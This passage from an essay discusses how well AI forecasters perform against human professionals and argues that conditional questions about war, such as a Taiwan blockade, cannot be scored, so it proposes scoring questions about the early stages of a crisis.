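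AI forecasters have become very good, but they do not solve this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question in a summer 2026 tournament. That gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, and it is down from about 20 points in spring 2025. But the questions that matter most for war are conditional, such as whether China would fire on American escorts if it blockaded Taiwan. Nobody can score a forecast on that question unless the blockade happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still need to test.

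Questions about the early stages of a crisis would be easier to score. Tournament organizers could ask whether the Chinese coast guard will board a ship bound for Taiwan before June, or whether a government will publicly blame a rival for a power cut within a month. With enough such questions, they could learn within a few years which forecasters judge the early stages well, though whether a crisis would lead to war would remain a matter of opinion.
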